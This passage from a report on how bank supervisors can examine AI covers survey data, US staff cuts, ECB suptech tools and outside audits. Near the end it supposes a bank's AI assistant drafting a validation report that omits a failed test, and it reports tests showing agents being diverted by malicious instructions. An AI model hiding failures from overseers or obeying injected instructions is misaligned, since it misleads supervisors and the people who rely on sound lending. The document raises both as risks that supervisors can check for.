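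Few of them used generative AI much themselves. Only 2%, about three of the 148, described sustained use. Another 32% were running pilots or had deployed it to a limited extent, 30% were exploring it, and 36% said it did not yet apply to their work. By comparison, 30% of financial institutions said they had fully deployed it.

### What these answers can show

The 54% figure is the most relevant here because it concerns the ability to examine AI, but it reflects authorities' opinions of themselves. They may have reason to report a weakness to get a bigger budget, or to hide one to avoid criticism. Some may overrate themselves because they have never examined an AI model closely enough to discover what they can't do. The figure also counts each authority equally, whatever its size, so it doesn't show whether the ECB or the Federal Reserve is able to examine AI.

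A practical test would be better evidence. Someone could give a team of examiners a lending model with ten planted faults, such as training data that include payments missed after the loan decision, and count how many they find.

The gap between 2% and 30% is even harder to interpret because supervisors chose between "sustained deployment with continuous improvement" and several weaker descriptions, while firms reported whether they had "fully deployed" the technology. A bank and a supervisor with the same chatbot might well have given different answers. Examiners also don't need to use generative AI to examine it. They can find out that a bank's agent misreads payslips without having an agent themselves. Fernández and colleagues accept that supervisors don't need to match banks' technology, but think a widening gap could weaken supervision over time. Some of them work for Digital Transformation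 Solutions, which runs a technology platform for governments and may benefit if supervisors buy more technology.

Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) counted any kind of AI and reported a very different figure. More than 75% of 35 supervisory authorities used AI, up from 24.2% a year earlier. With so few respondents, a change in who answered could explain part of the rise.

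The surveys agree more on what supervisors lack. Almost half of regulators named training and capacity as the main barrier to adopting AI, according to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*. Only 17% of industry respondents put training and capacity among their top six issues. Poorer countries are further behind. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) reports that 85% of authorities in advanced economies use some form of suptech, compared with 53% in emerging and developing economies.

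### Staff cuts in the United States

All three federal bank supervisors in the United States have been shrinking while banks adopt AI.

| Agency | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | 3,618 posts (financial year 2024) | 2,767 (financial year 2026, estimate) | −24% |
| FDIC | over 6,300 staff (before the 2025 cuts) | just over 5,000 (1 January 2026) | −20% |
| Federal Reserve, supervision division | nearly 500 authorised posts | about 350 (plan for the end of 2026) | −30% |

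Posts in the OCC's supervision programme fall from 3,090 to 2,455 in a single year, according to the agency's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. These figures include lawyers and support staff as well as examiners. The OCC's *Program Summary by Budget Activity* shows that the agency had once planned a deeper cut, to 2,571 posts in all. But Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026) reports that the agency offered staff another round of buyouts in June 2026, so the final number may be lower than the estimate.

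The Federal Reserve's figures come from a staff memo quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). Reuters' *Fed's Bowman plans to cut bank supervision unit by about 30%* confirms the size of the cut, citing an email to staff. The cut applies to the Washington division, which sets policy and oversees examinations. Most Fed examiners work for its 12 regional banks.

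Staff totals can hide the loss of a small team that nobody else can replace. Sources told Risk.net that some OCC teams were losing well over two thirds of their staff (*How staff exodus could leave the OCC high and dry*). The FDIC division that deals with large and complex banks lost more than 20% of its staff in 2025, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026).

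The FDIC says it will still have enough examiners to carry out every full examination the law requires, and it now has fewer banks to supervise. But it will do fewer targeted reviews, which look closely at one part of a bank, at banks with between $10 billion and $30 billion in assets, and it will assign those banks fewer dedicated examiners. Most of these banks are also smaller than those for which the agencies expect their 2026 guidance on models to matter. A bank of this size could therefore adopt an AI lending system with little guidance on how to validate it and less chance that an examiner will look at it.

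The FDIC can't reverse the cuts quickly, because a new examiner takes three years to train. Someone hired in January 2027 to examine banks' AI would finish training in early 2030. As of mid-February 2026, 797 of the agency's remaining staff, or 17%, were eligible to retire that year.

### Specialists and their pay

The agencies' staffing totals don't show how many people can examine an AI model. The nearest published figure covers the FDIC's most advanced IT examiners. In 2024, 53% of them were eligible to retire, rising to 63% by 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Inspector General Report Points to Banks' Cybersecurity Risks*. These examiners check things such as network security, and only some of them could judge whether a bank had tested a boosted-tree model properly.

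A large supervisor may not need many specialists. Suppose that examining one AI system takes five specialists eight weeks (the figures are invented), which is 40 weeks of work, or about a year for one person. If each of the 113 banking groups under direct ECB supervision had one critical AI system, and the ECB examined each system every three years, it would need about 38 specialists. If each specialist cost €200,000 a year, the total would be €7.6 million a year, or 1.1% of the €690 million the ECB spent on supervision in 2025. With ten critical systems at each bank, the ECB would need about 380 specialists, who would be much harder to recruit.

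Pay is one obstacle to recruiting data scientists. The OCC budgeted an average of about $182,000 in pay per post for the 2025 financial year, or $265,000 with benefits. Goldman Sachs spent about $360,000 per employee on pay and benefits in 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. These averages cover very different jobs, so they are only a rough guide to what a data scientist could earn at each place. But a supervisor can't outbid an AI company, and job security is a weaker attraction at an agency that keeps offering buyouts.

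The ECB has been adding specialists. It reports that its direct staff costs rose by €30.4 million in 2025, partly because it finished replacing consultants with its own employees in inspections and investigations of internal models. This keeps the knowledge at the ECB after an investigation ends. The ECB has also trained existing staff. By November 2024, about 3,500 people across European banking supervision had taken courses on innovation and AI, according to *The use of AI technology for banking supervision* (Vero, 2024). Such courses can teach examiners what to ask about an AI agent, but probably not how to test one.

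### What the ECB has built

The ECB has one of the best-documented sets of suptech tools. Machado (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, describes four that could bear on examining AI, some more directly than others:

| Tool | What it does | Possible use in examining a bank's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Athena | Searches and summarises millions of pages, and shows its sources | Finding gaps in a model's documentation |
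| Delphi | Combines market indicators with news and social media to flag risks at banks | Very little |
| Medusa | Gathers findings and the measures that followed them, with search and statistics | Comparing findings about similar models |
| Virtual Lab | Gives supervisors and data scientists a shared cloud workspace for code and AI prototypes | Building and sharing tests |

During an inspection, a bank may send thousands of pages in its own language. Athena, which the ECB upgraded with large language models in 2025, translates them. The inspector can then give it a list of questions, such as which borrowers the bank left out of the training data, and it answers from the documents and identifies the passages it used. This could save days of reading, but Athena can only find what the bank has written down. If the bank never tested its model on self-employed borrowers, the inspector has to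 notice that the test is missing.

Medusa is the closest of the four to a tool for examining models. In 2024 Vero described it as an AI application that checks reports on internal models for consistency, so it would examine the inspectors' reports rather than the banks' models. If two inspection teams found the same weakness in two banks' default estimates, and one graded it F2 and the other F4, a tool like this could reveal the difference before the ECB sends its decisions.

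Neither Machado nor Vero gives a measured effect for any of these four tools, but the ECB does publish results for other kinds of work. Hoppe (2025), in *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*, credits a tool called Heimdall with helping to cut the time for assessing new board members from 109 days in 2023 to 97 in 2024. Heimdall translates candidates' questionnaires and flags possible problems. This comparison covers only two years, so other changes may have contributed. Software robots do some routine tasks up to 15 times faster than people.

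So far, these tools mostly speed up reading, searching and paperwork. That still helps if inspectors use the time they save to test models. Machado expects them to spend more time challenging banks' analyses, but the ECB has published no figures showing whether they do.

An older tool, OSICredit, could help more directly. The ECB built it to check loan quality and has used it since 2020. It takes in data on a bank's individual loans and uses machine learning to pick out files that inspectors should read. Inspectors could probably also use it to find files in which an AI agent's reading of a payslip doesn't fit the borrower's later payments, and then compare those files with the originals.

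ECB Watch's *AI Principles* argues that building such tools may also teach supervisors about the technology that banks use. This is plausible, because a supervisor who has seen Athena give a confident-sounding wrong answer will know to ask how a bank checks its own assistant.

### Using AI to examine AI

The best argument for using AI to examine AI is that there is too much material for people to read. If a bank's lending agent handles 2,000 applications a day and takes 200 steps on each, its log grows by 400,000 entries a day. At five seconds an entry, one person would need about 14 working weeks to read one day's log. An AI model could read all of it and pass the 50 strangest cases to an examiner. It could also write thousands of invented loan files for testing, or reword the same application in a hundred ways to see whether the agent's recommendation changes.

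Supervisors have begun to use AI for similar work. Fernández and colleagues describe a central bank whose internal agent identifies high-risk areas at supervised firms and suggests next steps. Reviews that used to take a week now take less than a day, and the agent flags issues that staff might have missed. The agent assesses firms rather than their AI models. Project Noor, the BIS prototype, is meant to explain the models' decisions.

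The main objection is that supervisors would come to depend on the companies whose models they are supposed to check. Vero's slides show that the ECB uses outside companies' language models in an environment it controls, and that those companies are not allowed to train their models on its data. These precautions protect confidential information, but they don't help if the ECB's model and a bank's model make the same mistakes, which is fairly likely even when the models come from different developers.

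A supervisor whose own inspections relied on a foundation model could also be more hesitant to order banks to stop using it, and an outage at the developer could stop the banks' work and the supervisor's at the same time. Using the public cloud raises the same problem, because the providers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose services to banks European and British authorities now oversee. Authorities that use the public cloud are about 47% more likely to have working AI tools, according to BIS research cited by Fernández and colleagues, though richer authorities may simply be more likely to have both.

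A supervisor can reduce its dependence on suppliers by running a model itself. South Korea's central bank has its own generative AI model on a network cut off from the outside. This protects its data and keeps the model available if a supplier withdraws. It also requires money and skilled staff, and few supervisors could build anything as capable as the leading commercial models.

Machado also worries that banks will use AI to write what they send to supervisors, and that supervisors will use AI to read it. Suppose a bank's AI assistant drafts a fluent validation report that leaves out a failed test. The supervisor's assistant summarises the report accurately, and nobody learns about the failure. Machado recommends that supervisors sample the raw data, compare the bank's account with independent indicators, and question anything that looks too neat. He also warns that supervisors who routinely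 accept AI's output could lose the ability to challenge it.

These are good reasons to use AI to find things to check and to leave the conclusions to people. A supervisor should also measure how many faults its tool misses by planting known ones in old model files, just as a bank can plant errors to test its loan officers. Inspectors would then know how carefully to check the files the tool had passed.

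### Borrowing expertise

Supervisors can share specialists, which helps small authorities most because they may need an AI expert for only a few weeks a year. The ECB's work with 13 banks on credit scoring and fraud detection drew on staff from the Dutch central bank, the Bundesbank and the ECB itself. The ECB has also brought in 11 people from national authorities for six to 12 months to help develop its generative AI tools. They then take what they have learned back to their own authorities. ECB experts also join the teams that examine critical technology providers under DORA. Since January 2026, the lead overseer has reimbursed the ECB for their time, so banks' supervisory fees no longer cover it.

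Hiring outsiders is quicker than training staff. Even after bringing some work in-house, the ECB spent €37.1 million on consultants for its main supervisory tasks in 2025. British regulators can order a bank to commission and pay for a report from an independent "skilled person". They could use this power to have a specialist test an AI lending agent that their own staff couldn't assess.

A growing number of firms sell audits of AI systems that cover areas such as bias and explainability. Fernández and colleagues think these audits could fill part of the gap, but expect most financial uses of AI to fall into lower-risk categories that are less likely to be independently audited. The auditors may also want to sell other services to the same banks. A supervisor can limit this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and the tests itself, but it needs someone on staff who can tell a thorough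 audit from a superficial one.

Government bodies that test AI models can tell supervisors about weaknesses that affect many banks. The Bank of England already works with the UK's AI Security Institute. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. If a bank uses an agent built on that model to read loan documents, its examiner could ask what the bank has done about this weakness. These bodies test general abilities and weaknesses, so the examiner would still have to check whether the agent makes sound lending decisions.

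Supervisors can also use questions developed by other authorities. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. The toolkit is not binding and covers every stage of an AI system's life and types of AI ranging from older machine learning to agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) notes that it also covers dependence on AI suppliers. In IA talks AI's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, discusses the questions that regulators can ask firms.

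IOSCO wrote the toolkit for capital markets, but many of its questions about testing, suppliers and human oversight apply equally to a lending model. They give an inexperienced examiner a place to start, but are less help in judging the answers, such as noticing that a test on past loans leaves out refused applicants.
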